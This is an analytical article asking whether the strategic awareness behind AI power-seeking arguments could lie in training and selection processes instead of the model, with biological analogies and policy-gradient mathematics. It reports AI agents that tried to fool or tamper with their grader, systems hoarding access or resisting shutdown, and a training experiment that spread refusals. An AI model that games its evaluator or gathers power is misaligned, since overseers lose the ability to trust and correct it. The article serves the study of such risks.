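# Strategic awareness in the training and selection process rather than in the AI system

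## The awareness premise and the proposal to relocate it

In the study of risks from artificial intelligence (AI), strategic awareness means an AI system's understanding of what power over people would bring about. Many arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe assume that a system uses this understanding to work out that power would help it achieve its goal, and then seeks power. A rival proposal places the understanding in the processes that shape the system and choose between its versions: the training algorithm, the developers who revise a model and try again, experiments on live users, and competition in the market. On this view, these processes can produce power-gaining behaviour even if the system understands nothing about power, much as natural selection gave animals survival behaviour without giving them a concept of death.

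The best-known statement of the assumption is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The report examines an argument with six premises: (1) by 2070, people will be able to build a certain kind of AI system; (2) they will have strong incentives to do so; (3) it will be much harder to build versions that never seek power in unintended ways than versions that do but look good enough to deploy; (4) some deployed versions will seek power in such ways, at a cost of more than a trillion dollars; (5) this will grow into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity; and (6) that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the probability that all six are true at about 5% in 2021 and above 10% a year later.

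The kind of system in question has three properties. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans to reach objectives, using a model of the world. Strategic awareness requires that this model give a fairly accurate picture of the effects of getting and keeping power over people and their real-world surroundings. A system with this property could tell, about as well as a person can, what would follow if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game. Today's language models can easily describe the effects of having more computing power or resisting shutdown, but a strategically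 aware system must also use this knowledge in its planning.

Carlsmith counts a system as planning, or as aware, if it really does these things or does something so close that the difference would not affect predictions of its behaviour. This matters for the rival proposal because the definition does not require any particular internal mechanism. A system that had only habits would qualify if they matched an aware planner's choices in every circumstance.

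The argument needs strategic awareness because a bad goal does not produce power-seeking by itself. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, supplies town A and leaves town B in the dark. Its objectives are wrong and the harm may be serious, yet it does not try to hack into more computers or resist its removal. To get from the bad goal to power-seeking, Carlsmith relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals all have a reason to seek it. The inference has three conditions: the system would plan in pursuit of a problematic objective in some circumstance, power would promote that objective there, and the system's models put it in a position to recognise this. Without the third condition, the inference fails because nothing in the system connects the usefulness of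 power to what the system does.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, names the two sides of this gap. "Goal Realization" is the claim that things like power would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals. "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of agents would actually pursue such things. Thorstad doubts that the first leads to the second, because agents have several goals at once. Money would serve many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank. Ignorance is a simpler obstacle, since someone who doesn't know that banks hold money will not rob one either, whatever their scruples.

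Carlsmith has kept the requirement in later work. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* lists strategic awareness among the things an AI needs before its search can turn up a plan to take over. *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025) repeats the point and adds that existing AI agents meet many of the prerequisites. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* instead assumes that any system better than the best humans at military, business and political strategy could model power accurately, so that superintelligence implies strategic awareness. If that is right, the proposal to relocate awareness makes little difference for superintelligent strategists, but it matters for systems that are weaker, narrower or strong in some other field.

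### Two neighbouring ideas

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) use the researcher Ajeya Cotra's term "situational awareness" for a model's skill at identifying which general knowledge applies to itself and its present context, and using that knowledge when choosing actions. This includes knowing that it is a machine-learning system, how people probably trained it, and which behaviour its supervisors are looking for. A 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of their questions about architecture and training.

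Either kind of awareness can occur without the other. A program might model wars and elections superbly without representing itself as a program, and a chatbot might recognise that it is in a test without having any model of what control over a data centre would bring. Arbital's *Big-picture strategic awareness*, which Carlsmith cites for a closely related concept, combines the two: its list starts with the system realising that it is an AI on a computer, surrounded by programmers, and ends with a complicated outside world that bears on its goals. The strongest current systems plainly have at least the situational kind. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites a capability evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 agents directed much of their activity at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. The agents themselves knew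 they were being graded, so there is no need to locate that knowledge in the training process.

Consciousness is also a separate matter. Ngo and colleagues warn readers not to confuse their term, situational awareness, with awareness in the philosophical or psychological sense, and strategic awareness likewise concerns what a model represents and how it uses the representation. *Self-Awareness*, a proposed taxonomy with tests, distinguishes the three by why they matter: consciousness bears on whether a system deserves moral concern, strategic awareness on whether it is the kind of agent in Carlsmith's argument, and situational awareness on failures of alignment. Someone who calls a training process or a market "aware" can also mean only that it represents things and uses those representations, without supposing that it feels anything.

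### Which loops count as outer

The proposal's term "outer loop" here means any process outside the trained system's own computation that changes the system, or chooses between versions of it, based on results. The trained system is the model as it runs, with its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) fixed.

Machine-learning researchers use "outer loop" more narrowly, which can cause confusion. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes an inner loop that trains a learner and an outer loop that uses the outcomes to work out which learning algorithms do best. In that usage, gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights to lower its error or raise its reward, normally belongs to the inner loop. In the present argument it counts as outer, because the point of reference is the network rather than the learning algorithm,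 and gradient descent acts on the network from outside. An algorithm that tunes or selects among learners while they are still in training is more clearly called a "meta-learning loop".

Four outer loops matter for AI systems as companies now build and sell them. The paces below are rough.

| Loop | What varies | Measure | What survives | Pace | Foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | The network's weights | Error on training data, or reward for behaviour in training | Small changes that improve the measure | Seconds or minutes per update, with very many updates in a run | None: each update depends on results already in |
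| Developer iteration | Data, reward functions, settings, candidate models | Test scores, safety evaluations, staff impressions | The recipe and the version that staff prefer | Days to months | Yes: staff reason about what a change will do |
| A/B tests | Versions of a live product, shown to different groups of users | Clicks, ratings, return visits, revenue | The version with the better figures | Days to weeks | Partial: staff pick the versions and the measure, and the comparison only tallies results |
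| Selection in deployment and the market | Models, products, firms | Use, sales, investment | Models that attract users and money, and the successors built on them | Months to years | Scattered: buyers and firms look ahead for themselves, and no one does for the whole |

These loops are nested. Developers set up the gradient descent, A/B tests inform the developers, and market competition determines which developers can pay for another round. Even the outermost loop can run without anyone intending it to. Lo and Zhao describe lineages of models that replicate through deployment, vary through training and compete for computing resources, capital and attention, and they point out that none of this requires an intention to reproduce.

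### The argument in four steps

With the loops in view, the proposal runs as follows.

1. Behaviour that gains or keeps influence can raise a system's score, or its chance of staying in use.
2. The loops keep what scores well, whether or not the system represents why it scores well.
3. So a system can come to behave in power-gaining ways without representing power.
4. So the strategic awareness belongs to the loop.

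The argument combines several literatures. Carlsmith supplied the premise that the argument revises. Krueger and colleagues contributed the idea that an outer loop can respond to an incentive hidden from the learner inside it, and Lo and Zhao gave an account of selection between deployed systems. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* provides the general rule behind step 2. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) make the case for step 3 in *Misalignment or misuse?*.

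Step 1 is only the claim that influence *can* be useful. In a small example from Carlsmith's report, OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide and seek in a simulated space, rewarding the hiders only for staying unseen and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams learned to take control of the movable blocks and ramps, though they got no reward for touching them. Carlsmith leaves open how much planning went on inside the agents.

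*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues, to the contrary, that people select AI for usefulness, which makes systems submissive and sycophantic, and that nothing in the selection or the learning algorithms would induce a desire for power. That may well be true of desires, but step 1 does not mention desires, and a flattering assistant that keeps its users has more influence than a blunt one that loses them. The objection is stronger as a point about which way selection pushes. Where people can see a grab for power, they can select against it, and Carlsmith expects training to do so strongly. In Lo and Zhao's model, selection can even favour systems that help humans at a disadvantage to themselves, when people preferentially restore such systems after failures and the systems still depend on being restored. So step 1 is most plausible where the gain in influence goes unnoticed or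 looks like good service.

For step 2, *The behavioral selection model* describes a cleaning robot with a circuit that triggers a grabbing routine whenever rubbish appears near the centre of its view. If grabbing rubbish is rewarded, reinforcement learning (training by reward) strengthens the circuits that led to the grabbing. The circuit doesn't have to represent reward or the purpose of cleaning. In general, a pattern of computation gains influence over a system's behaviour when the behaviour it causes gets it selected. This seems close to undeniable for gradient descent. It holds less strictly when developers do the selecting, because they can look into why a model scored well and reject it if they dislike the answer.

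Step 3 applies the rule to power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reach it while answering the objection that an advanced AI might run on many competing rules of thumb and never pursue any goal consistently enough to seek power for the sake of that goal. Their main reply is that such an AI would plan anyway, because planning is so flexible and useful. Step 3 comes from their fallback reply, that even if the AI could not plan, training would still have selected its rules of thumb for their usefulness to goals, and useful rules "may well include dangerous instrumental behaviours". They describe this part of their discussion as somewhat speculative. Carlsmith sketches a similar argument in a footnote, without mentioning plans or awareness. If a system reliably brings about some outcome across many complex circumstances, and its behaviour should carry over to a new circumstance where power would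 promote that outcome, then we should expect it to seek power there. He grants the argument but thinks it is strongest when something like planning is expected to develop, and weaker if training favoured the outcome only when no visible power-seeking came with it.

Whether step 3 is coherent depends on how power-seeking is defined. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* counts an AI as trying to take over only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will lead to takeover, so unaware takeover-seeking is a contradiction. *SysAdmin* (2026), a benchmark that casts the model as a system administrator, defines power-seeking by conduct: acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task requires. It notes that this can happen even when the agent believes it is serving the goal. Step 3 needs this second kind of definition, which also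 covers a lot of conduct that is far from catastrophic. Thorstad's demand for evidence about the *degree* of power that agents would pursue therefore applies here. Training can reward a habit of hoarding access permissions thousands of times, but it has never rewarded disempowering humanity, so a system could come to do that only by extending habits it learned on smaller things.

Step 4 does not follow from step 3, because if the system has no representation of power, it may be that nothing has one. The argument needs a further premise, roughly that whenever behaviour looks like the product of strategic understanding, some part of the process behind it has that understanding. But search alone does not amount to awareness. A burglar who tries every combination will open the safe without needing to know what is in it. The field's vocabulary can obscure this distinction. Krueger and colleagues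 say that an incentive can be "revealed" to an outer loop, which suggests that the loop discovers something, but they define the term purely by behaviour. An incentive is revealed to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to act on it more often than by chance.

The loops meet Carlsmith's definition to very different degrees. Gradient descent computes an error and a direction that reduces it, but it has no model of the world and makes no plans. An A/B test only compares two sets of figures. Developers do plan using a model of the world, including a fair idea of what power brings, but they ordinarily plan to improve the product rather than to increase its power over people. The understanding and the pressure towards influence can therefore belong to different parts of the process, with no single part having both. A defender of step 4 has to either treat the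 whole arrangement as one subject or loosen the meaning of "awareness", and each option allows competing rewrites of Carlsmith's premise.

For some dangers, it hardly matters whether the awareness is in the AI or in the process that trains and selects it, because the conduct in step 3 is harmful either way. The location does matter for scenarios in which an AI behaves well for years while waiting for an opportunity that has never come up before. Such waiting depends on predicting the opportunity, and a process that only keeps what has already scored well does not make predictions.

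## Survival behaviour without a concept of death

Natural selection is the standard example of a process that produces clever-looking behaviour that nobody devised. It requires that organisms differ, that offspring resemble their parents, and that the differences affect how many offspring survive. Over many generations, traits that lead to more descendants become common, whether or not the organisms know why those traits work.

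### A bacterium and a toxin

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims by rotating several long filaments called flagella. When their motors all turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell along in a fairly straight run of about a second. When some motors switch to clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles on the spot for a fraction of a second, then sets off in a more or less random new direction. It cannot steer. It can only tumble more often or less often, and that is enough to get it away from a harmful chemical:

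1. Molecules of the chemical act on receptors in the cell's outer layers, and the receptors switch on an enzyme inside.
2. The enzyme activates a small messenger protein, which drifts to the motors and makes clockwise turning, and so tumbling, more likely.
3. A slower reaction adjusts the receptors until a steady level of the chemical no longer has any effect. The enzyme's activity therefore depends on whether the level has risen or fallen over the last few seconds.
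4. A cell heading towards the source soon tumbles, while a cell heading away keeps going. The runs are longer in the safe direction, so the cell gradually moves off.

The cell tracks only recent changes in the state of its receptors. Nothing in it represents poison, damage or dying. It will swim away from a harmless chemical that affects the right receptors, but it does not change how it swims in response to a poison that affects none of them.

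Cells that swam away from toxins left more descendants than cells that swam into them, so the wiring for swimming away spread. No single cell could have learned to avoid lethal toxins from experience, because a cell that swam into one died.

### An opossum plays dead

The Virginia opossum, a North American marsupial about the size of a cat, plays dead when threatened. It falls on its side and curls up, with its mouth open and its eyes slightly open. As Monsó and Danón describe in *Death in Mind*, its tongue turns blue, its breathing, heart rate and temperature drop sharply, it urinates and defecates, and its glands release a green fluid that smells of rot. It does not react even if a predator picks it up, shakes it or cuts it. Monsó and Danón think the opossum probably has no idea that it is playing dead. The behaviour seems to be innate and varies very little, which makes it more like a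 pupil widening in fear than a decision.

An opossum's death display works by misleading predators. A predator that thinks the opossum has been dead for a long time may reject it as unfit to eat. One that thinks it has just died may put it aside for later, or pay less attention to it, because dead animals don't run away. Either mistake gives the opossum a chance to leave. If ancestors that only went limp sometimes escaped, and those that also smelled of rot escaped a little more often, selection could have built up the display one sign at a time. This sequence is a reconstruction, but no step in it requires an opossum to understand how the display affects predators.

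Monsó and Danón argue that the opossum's display is evidence of a concept of death in its predators rather than in the opossum. They compare it to a peacock's tail, which makes sense only if peahens find it attractive, whether or not the peacock knows this. The signs in the display have little in common except that they all indicate death, so the best explanation, they argue, is that the display exploits the predators' concept of death. A sceptic could reply that the predators need only a few separate reflexes, such as avoiding rotten smells and losing interest in motionless prey. But Monsó and Danón point out that these predators hunt many species and may be meeting an opossum for the first time, so they must recognise death in an animal whose corpse is new to them. This makes fixed reflexes less likely but does not rule them out, since rot smells similar in many species.

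The inference also does not extend to every animal that goes still. Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró (2020), in *Death is common, so is understanding it*, accept that much apparent death-feigning is closer to paralysis. In some insects, heartbeat and breathing speed up during the stillness, which probably helps only because predators are attracted to movement. They compare animals with fuller death-feigning displays to an insect that looks and sways like a leaf in the wind but has no concept of leaf or wind.

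If Monsó and Danón are right, the predator, rather than the opossum, has some understanding of death. But the predator doesn't understand the trick, or the trick would fail. Neither animal has in mind the strategy of looking dead until the predator loses interest and then escaping.

### What a concept of death requires

According to *How to Tell If Animals Can Understand Death* (Monsó, 2019), an animal can have a concept of death without a human grasp of mortality, so the claim that the opossum's display involves no such concept is not trivial. An animal has a minimal concept of death if it can classify some dead individuals as dead with some reliability. Being dead here means that the individual does not do what the animal expects living ones to do, and cannot start doing it again. The animal need not know that everything dies, that it will die itself, or what causes death. Monsó supports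 this with a thought experiment in which people discover that some of them will never die. Even then, the news that Smith had died would still mean what it means now.

The important word in the definition is "classify". Ants remove dead nestmates from the nest, so they can tell the dead from the living in ordinary conditions. Oleic acid, which dead ants give off, triggers the removal. When experimenters put it on live ants, their nestmates carried them out too, even though they were moving. Rats will similarly bury anaesthetised rats, or pieces of wood, that smell of decay. Monsó calls this discrimination. Classification is more flexible because the animal can respond to the same sign in different ways, ignore it, or discover that it has made a mistake.

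By this standard, quite a few animals may understand death. Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró name three conditions for acquiring the concept: enough cognitive ability to process the loss of function and its permanence, enough experience of death to learn from, and an emotional reason to pay attention, such as hunger or attachment. More of one can make up for less of another. They consider large predators strong candidates. Lions catch only about 13% of the topi antelope and 26% of the gazelles they hunt, so they have good reason to notice when a hunt has succeeded, and prey that only seems dead can injure them. Social insects are poor candidates because their responses are so rigid. Many researchers think the concept is rare outside humans, but they usually mean something closer to the human concept, so part of the disagreement is about how much the concept should require.

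An opossum might have a minimal concept of death because it eats other animals, but its death display does not depend on one. On Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró's account, the concept comes only from experience, whereas the display appears to be innate. A creature can understand something in one part of its life and exploit the same thing without understanding it in another, so understanding has to be assessed separately for each behaviour.

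### Reasons that nobody has

The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the reason a trait is useful a "free-floating rationale" when no organism or designer ever represented that reason. Playing dead is useful because some predators lose interest in corpses, and this helped make the behaviour common long before any biologist worked it out. Dennett uses the phrase "competence without comprehension" for organisms that behave this way, such as a bacterium that is good at avoiding certain poisons but understands nothing about them.

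*Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* (2025) discusses Dennett's comparison of a termite mound with Antoni Gaudí's Sagrada Família in Barcelona. The two look alike, but Gaudí planned his church in advance, while no termite has a plan of the mound. Dennett complicates this contrast by also comparing the brain to a termite colony. If human comprehension comes from cells that comprehend nothing, then a lack of comprehension in the parts of a larger process doesn't show that the whole lacks it. The useful question is whether the parts together do what a comprehending mind does, such as representing a possible outcome before it happens and acting on that representation.

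Natural selection does not seem to know anything about the world. Dennett nevertheless holds that it can be fully understood only from what he calls the intentional stance, which explains something by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, objects that Mother Nature's "beliefs" explain nothing, because she simply does what she "desires". This is a serious objection. Suppose a human designer wants opossums to survive but wrongly believes that predators like the smell of rot. The designer will not give opossums that smell. Natural selection cannot make this mistake, because it has no opinion about predators. The predators determine which opossums survive. Since natural selection cannot be mistaken about the world, there is little point in saying that it knows about it.

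Biologists and philosophers also disagree about whether the language of agents does harm. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has called it a trap, useful in places but likely to mislead anyone thinking about the foundations of evolution. Dennett replied that Godfrey-Smith's book contained no embarrassing examples of biologists whom this language had misled. In *Agential thinking*, Veit (2021) tries to supply the missing case against it. He defines such thinking as modelling "an entity or process as making a choice in order to achieve a goal", which covers two very different candidates for agency.

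### The organism as agent and selection as agent

The philosopher Samir Okasha bases his book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) on this difference. Type 1 agential thinking treats the product of selection, usually an organism, as an agent, while type 2 treats the process of selection as one. In a review of the book, Wilson illustrates type 1 with a cactus. A biologist can think of the cactus as pursuing survival, and of its spines as its strategy against animals that would eat it, without supposing that a cactus thinks. Type 2 thinking would describe natural selection as choosing spines because it wanted cacti to survive.

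Okasha defends type 1 thinking provided that the organism has what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, its own fitness (roughly, its success in surviving and reproducing). This condition sometimes fails. In some flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria, the cell's energy-producing structures, make the plant unable to produce pollen. These genes usually pass to the next generation through seeds rather than pollen, so they can gain even though the plant loses one of its two ways of reproducing. Male sterility makes sense as a goal of those genes but not of the plant. Wilson replies that unity comes in degrees and that people remain agents despite much inner conflict. That seems right, and it makes the condition a guide rather than a strict test.

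A deeper problem for Type 2 thinking is that an agent needs a goal, and Okasha finds no general theoretical guarantee that natural selection maximises fitness, the obvious candidate. One reason is that the value of a trait often depends on how many other individuals have it.

In a hypothetical population, members meet at random in pairs and either share or grab. Two sharers have 3 offspring each. A grabber who meets a sharer has 5, and the sharer has none. Two grabbers have 1 each. If a fraction *p* of the population shares, sharers average 3*p* offspring and grabbers average 1 + 4*p*. Grabbers always average more, so grabbing spreads until nobody shares. The population average is 1 + 3*p* − *p*², which falls from 3 when everyone shares to 1 when no one does. At every step, selection favours the more successful type and lowers average reproductive success, which would be self-defeating if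 selection were an agent trying to raise fitness.

Attributing strategic awareness to a training process, rather than to the system it produces, is a type 2 claim. The biological case shows that purposeful-looking products are poor evidence of a purposeful process, but it doesn't refute the claim, because other processes may have features that natural selection lacks. On Wilson's reading of Okasha, even type 1 descriptions typically rest on facts that aren't psychological.

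### Can selection favour one of two inseparable traits?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini drew a much more radical conclusion from the mindlessness of selection in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Biologists maintain that selection favoured hearts for the pumping. But every animal that had the one had the other, and a process without a mind, on this view, cannot tell them apart. A human designer could settle the matter by intending the pumping and merely putting up with the noise. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, sets out their argument in steps that can be put like this:

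1. If selection favoured pumping and not thumping, then certain claims about what would have happened must be true, for example that if the two had come apart, pumping would have spread and thumping would not.
2. Such claims can be true only if selection is an agent with intentions or there are laws about which traits selection favours.
3. Selection has no mind.
4. There are no such laws, because whether a trait helps depends so heavily on circumstances.
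5. So it is never true that selection favoured one of two inseparable traits and not the other.

Sober accepts the first and third steps. His answer relies on a distinction he introduced in 1984 between selection *of* a trait, which happens when organisms that have it leave more descendants for whatever reason, and selection *for* a trait, which happens only when the trait itself causes that success. There was selection of both pumping and thumping, but selection for only pumping. The difference depends on what caused the success, so it exists whether or not anyone notices it.

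Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini agree that science can separate causes from things that merely accompany them. They say one can find out whether the whisky or the ice in a drink makes someone tipsy by serving each without the other. Sober points out that biologists can do the same with organisms. They can ask how an animal would fare if its heart pumped silently, or thumped without pumping, and in the laboratory they can disable one of two linked genes and then the other. Although the scientists have minds, they are discovering causal facts about a mindless process.

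Sober answers the fourth step with a model from the biologist Ronald Fisher. In the model, a population has more males than females, mating is random, and raising a son takes the same resources as raising a daughter. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so the rarer sex has more offspring per head. With 80 males, 20 females and 100 offspring, males average 1.25 offspring and females average 5, so there will be selection for producing daughters. This generalisation holds for any population of the kind described, real or imagined, and so supports the claims about what would have happened. If someone objects that it is only mathematics and that real laws must be empirical, Sober replies that the second step is then false, because generalisations of this kind support such claims without being laws in that sense. Fodor later denied that the book rejected the distinction between the two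 traits and said its main thesis was that there is no *theory* of selection for traits, but Fisher's model counts against that thesis too.

Prospect's review of the book grants that selection must take two tightly linked traits together or not at all, so selection is in that sense blind to the difference between them. But the review adds that only one of the traits helps survival. This seems to be the right answer to the objection, which assumes that only a mind could make one trait matter more than the other, when the world can do it too.

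The philosopher Ruth Millikan (1984) used history in a similar way to explain what it means for a trait to be *for* something. On accounts of this kind, a trait's function is the effect that led selection to preserve it in the organism's ancestors. A heart's function is to pump blood, even if it is too diseased to do so, because pumping blood is how earlier hearts helped their owners to reproduce. Veit, drawing on an earlier textbook, notes that the sun also has useful effects, such as warming the planets, but isn't for anything, because nobody made it for that purpose and no selection produced it. On the same account, the opossum's smell is literally for fooling predators, and saying so attributes no thought to the opossum or to evolution.

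Selection "knows" things only in the limited sense that its products carry information about what caused success in the past. Someone who studied the opossum's display closely could learn a fair amount about the animal's predators. But that information exists only in the form of the display, and selection can't consult it, combine it with other information or apply it to a case that hasn't come up.

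### No view of the future

Fodor also asked whether selection favoured polar bears for being white or for matching their surroundings. Blackburn (2007), in *Why Pigs Don't Have Wings*, thinks the answer is obviously matching, because camouflage helps animals everywhere and being white helps only where it provides camouflage. Tim Lewens, whose letter appeared alongside Blackburn's, sees no need to choose, because bears match the snow *by* being white. Both replies answer the objection, but the difference between the two properties would matter if the snow melted. The bears have white fur because it matched their surroundings, and it would then stop matching them. A designer who wanted camouflage and expected the snow to melt could have planned for another colour.

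Even animals that change colour with the seasons can fail to match their surroundings. The snowshoe hare of North America grows a white coat for winter, mainly in response to shortening days. Day length was a good guide to snow for thousands of years, but when the snow now comes late, the hares turn white anyway and stand out against the brown ground.

Sea turtle hatchlings usually come out of the sand at night and have to reach the water quickly. They crawl towards the brighter and lower part of the horizon. On a dark beach this is nearly always the sea, which reflects the sky, while dunes and plants make the land side dark and high. The rule contains nothing about water. Where people have put up street lamps and hotels behind the beach, the brightest part of the view may be inland, and the same rule then leads hatchlings away from the sea until they dry out, meet a predator or reach a road.

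Natural selection could not have prepared the turtles for this, because it works only through differences in survival that have already occurred. It could eventually correct the rule if some hatchlings were less drawn to lamps and passed that trait on, but this would take many deaths and would be slow, because sea turtles commonly take decades to reach breeding age. *Optimisation*, an essay on the difference between selective and predictive processes, explains that something that predicts how to reach a goal can find a new route when conditions change, as far as its model of the world allows. Behaviour shaped by selection need not aim at the outcome it usually produces, and it tends to work poorly in unfamiliar conditions.

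The two kinds of process often occur together, though, because natural selection, which has no foresight, can produce creatures that do, including humans. One reader of the essay suggests that this happens when surroundings vary so much that an animal that can calculate for itself does better than one with any fixed response. A person on the lit beach, for example, can see the hatchlings' mistake and carry them to the water.

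## How far gradient descent resembles natural selection

Gradient descent changes an AI system more often and in more detail than the other three outer loops do. Like natural selection, it keeps what works whether or not anyone understands why, and in one simple case the two processes follow the same equation. They differ in how they find improvements and in what determines whether a change is an improvement.

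### How a single update works

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability. Engineers often improve a policy with a method called policy gradient, which Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, set out before proposing a change to it. In plain terms, one update goes like this:

1. The model picks an action at random, according to its current probabilities. A language model picks one word after another in this way until it has a full answer.
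2. A person or a program scores the result with a number, the reward.
3. The training program subtracts the average reward it expected in that situation. The difference is called the advantage.
4. For every weight in the network, the program calculates how a tiny change would affect the probability of the action just taken.
5. It moves all the weights a small step. If the advantage was positive, the action becomes more likely in similar situations, and if it was negative, less likely.

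An assistant that books meetings might be able to ask for either one day of a user's calendar or the whole calendar. If seeing the whole calendar leads to slightly fewer clashes, and so raises its average reward from 1.0 to 1.1, the updates will make it ask for the whole calendar more often. Neither the assistant nor the training program has to represent the fact that access to people's calendars gives the assistant some influence over them.

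### The replicator equation

Biologists use the replicator equation to describe how the shares of different types change in a population. A type's share grows if it reproduces faster than average. The simplest kind of policy is a table that lists a probability for each action, and it follows the same equation under a variant of the method called natural policy gradient:

d*p*(*a*)/d*t* = *p*(*a*) × [*r*(*a*) − *R*]

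Here *p*(*a*) is the probability of action *a*, *r*(*a*) is the average reward it earns, and *R* is the average reward over all actions, weighted by their probabilities.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) derives the equation for a mixture of fixed policies, and the algebra is the same for a table of actions. Each action has an adjustable score, and its probability is proportional to *e* raised to that score. Ordinary gradient methods measure the size of a step by how far the scores move, while the natural gradient measures it by how far the probabilities move. Under the natural gradient, each score rises at a rate equal to the action's reward. But the probabilities must add up to 1, so an action becomes more likely only if its score rises faster than the average.

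Suppose the assistant starts by asking for the whole calendar 1% of the time. In a version of the equation that runs in rounds, each round multiplies every action's probability by its reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The odds of asking for the whole calendar start at 1 to 99 and grow by a factor of 1.1 ÷ 1.0 = 1.1 per round. They become even when 1.1ⁿ = 99, so *n* = ln 99 ÷ ln 1.1, or about 48 rounds. The probability is about 9% after 24 rounds, 50% after 48 and 91% after 72. (In the continuous equation, it takes about 46 units of time to reach 50%.) A difference in reward that would be hard to spot in a handful of trials has made a rare habit the usual one, and the arithmetic doesn't represent why the habit earns more reward.

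If the rewards are fixed, the average reward *R* never falls under this equation. It rises at a rate equal to the variance of the rewards across actions, a result related to Fisher's fundamental theorem in biology. By contrast, selection lowered average success in the game of sharing and grabbing, because each type's success depended on how many others shared. A training run with a fixed measure therefore looks more like an agent pursuing a goal than natural selection does in general. This removes one of Okasha's objections to treating selection as an agent. But steady progress on a measure isn't enough to make something an agent, since a ball rolling into a valley also gets steadily lower without having the valley floor as its goal.

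Even the steady progress can disappear when several learners train against one another. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) simulates rock-paper-scissors using the replicator equation. The probabilities of the three moves keep cycling, and the average reward stays at zero.

### What ordinary training does differently

Ordinary policy gradient only approximates the replicator equation. In the table case, it changes each action's score at the rate *p*(*a*) × [*r*(*a*) − *R*], so the action's own probability slows its growth a second time. Barzdukas and colleagues call the result a "warped" version of the equation. Hennes and colleagues show that a good action can take very long to spread if it starts out rare. A model seldom tries a rare action, so training has few chances to reinforce it. In the calendar example, with the same step size, the climb from 1% to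 50% would take about 540 units of time instead of 46, and the assistant would spend more than three quarters of that time below 5%.

Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the policies with the highest reward still eventually dominate. But if two policies earn equal reward, the one that started out more common becomes even more common relative to the other, whereas the replicator equation leaves their ratio unchanged. Ordinary training thus favours behaviour that is already common, and a clever strategy that a model almost never tries may not spread before the run ends.

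An action with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero under either rule. Both rules describe how existing options spread, so new options have to come from elsewhere, which in biology means mutation. In training, some come from the randomness in the model's choices. Developers often add a bonus for keeping the probabilities spread out, and Garrido-Merchán likens this bonus to mutation. How much strategy the updates can find therefore depends on what the model tries.

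A neural network also differs from a table because the same weights produce its behaviour in many situations, so rewarding it in one situation can change what it does in another. Barzdukas and colleagues demonstrated this with a small language model, Gemma 3 1B. They first trained it on sample answers from two invented characters. Alice answered multiple-choice questions correctly if they carried the label A and refused if they carried the label B, while Bob did the reverse. After this training, the model answered as each character about half the time. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on A-labelled questions only, rewarding correct answers but not the use of either name. The model began to answer almost always as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A-labelled questions and fell from 40% to zero on B-labelled ones, although the questions themselves were the same.

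In Sober's terms, there was selection *for* correct answers to A-labelled questions, and selection *of* Alice's name and her refusals, which came along with them. In another version, the two policies reasoned in different languages, and rewarding correct answers to B-labelled questions moved the model towards reasoning in Chinese. So a whole pattern of behaviour can spread because one part of it is rewarded. The experiments do not show training creating such a pattern, because the researchers had put both policies into the model beforehand.

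### Computed updates and a single learner

Natural selection works through variants that must first arise and then reproduce. Gradient descent instead calculates a direction of improvement for all the weights at once, even if there are billions of them. This makes it a far more efficient search, but the calculation covers only small changes to the current network. In ordinary policy gradient methods, it traces how the weights led to the action but not how the action led to the reward. Events between the two, such as a user granting access or a meeting going smoothly, enter the calculation only through a single number, the reward. The gradient therefore contains detailed information about causes inside the network but very little about causes in the world, which are the ones strategic awareness is about.

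Some training methods are partial exceptions. Hennes and colleagues describe systems with a "critic", a component that learns to predict how much reward will follow an action. A critic gives the training process a little foresight, but it need not represent how power would lead to that reward. Some other methods learn a model of the environment and use it to plan, so their training process does contain a model of the world.

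Gradient descent also needs no population of rivals. Garrido-Merchán explains that the replicator equation appears in learning when the steps become very small, however few learners there are. For example, under a simple rule for forming habits, when an action earns a reward *u* between 0 and 1, the learner raises the action's probability by α × *u* × [1 − *p*(*a*)], where α is a small step size, and shrinks all the other probabilities in proportion. The average change in *p*(*a*) is then α × *p*(*a*) × [*r*(*a*) − *R*], which is the replicator equation again, with the probabilities within one learner in place of the shares of a population.

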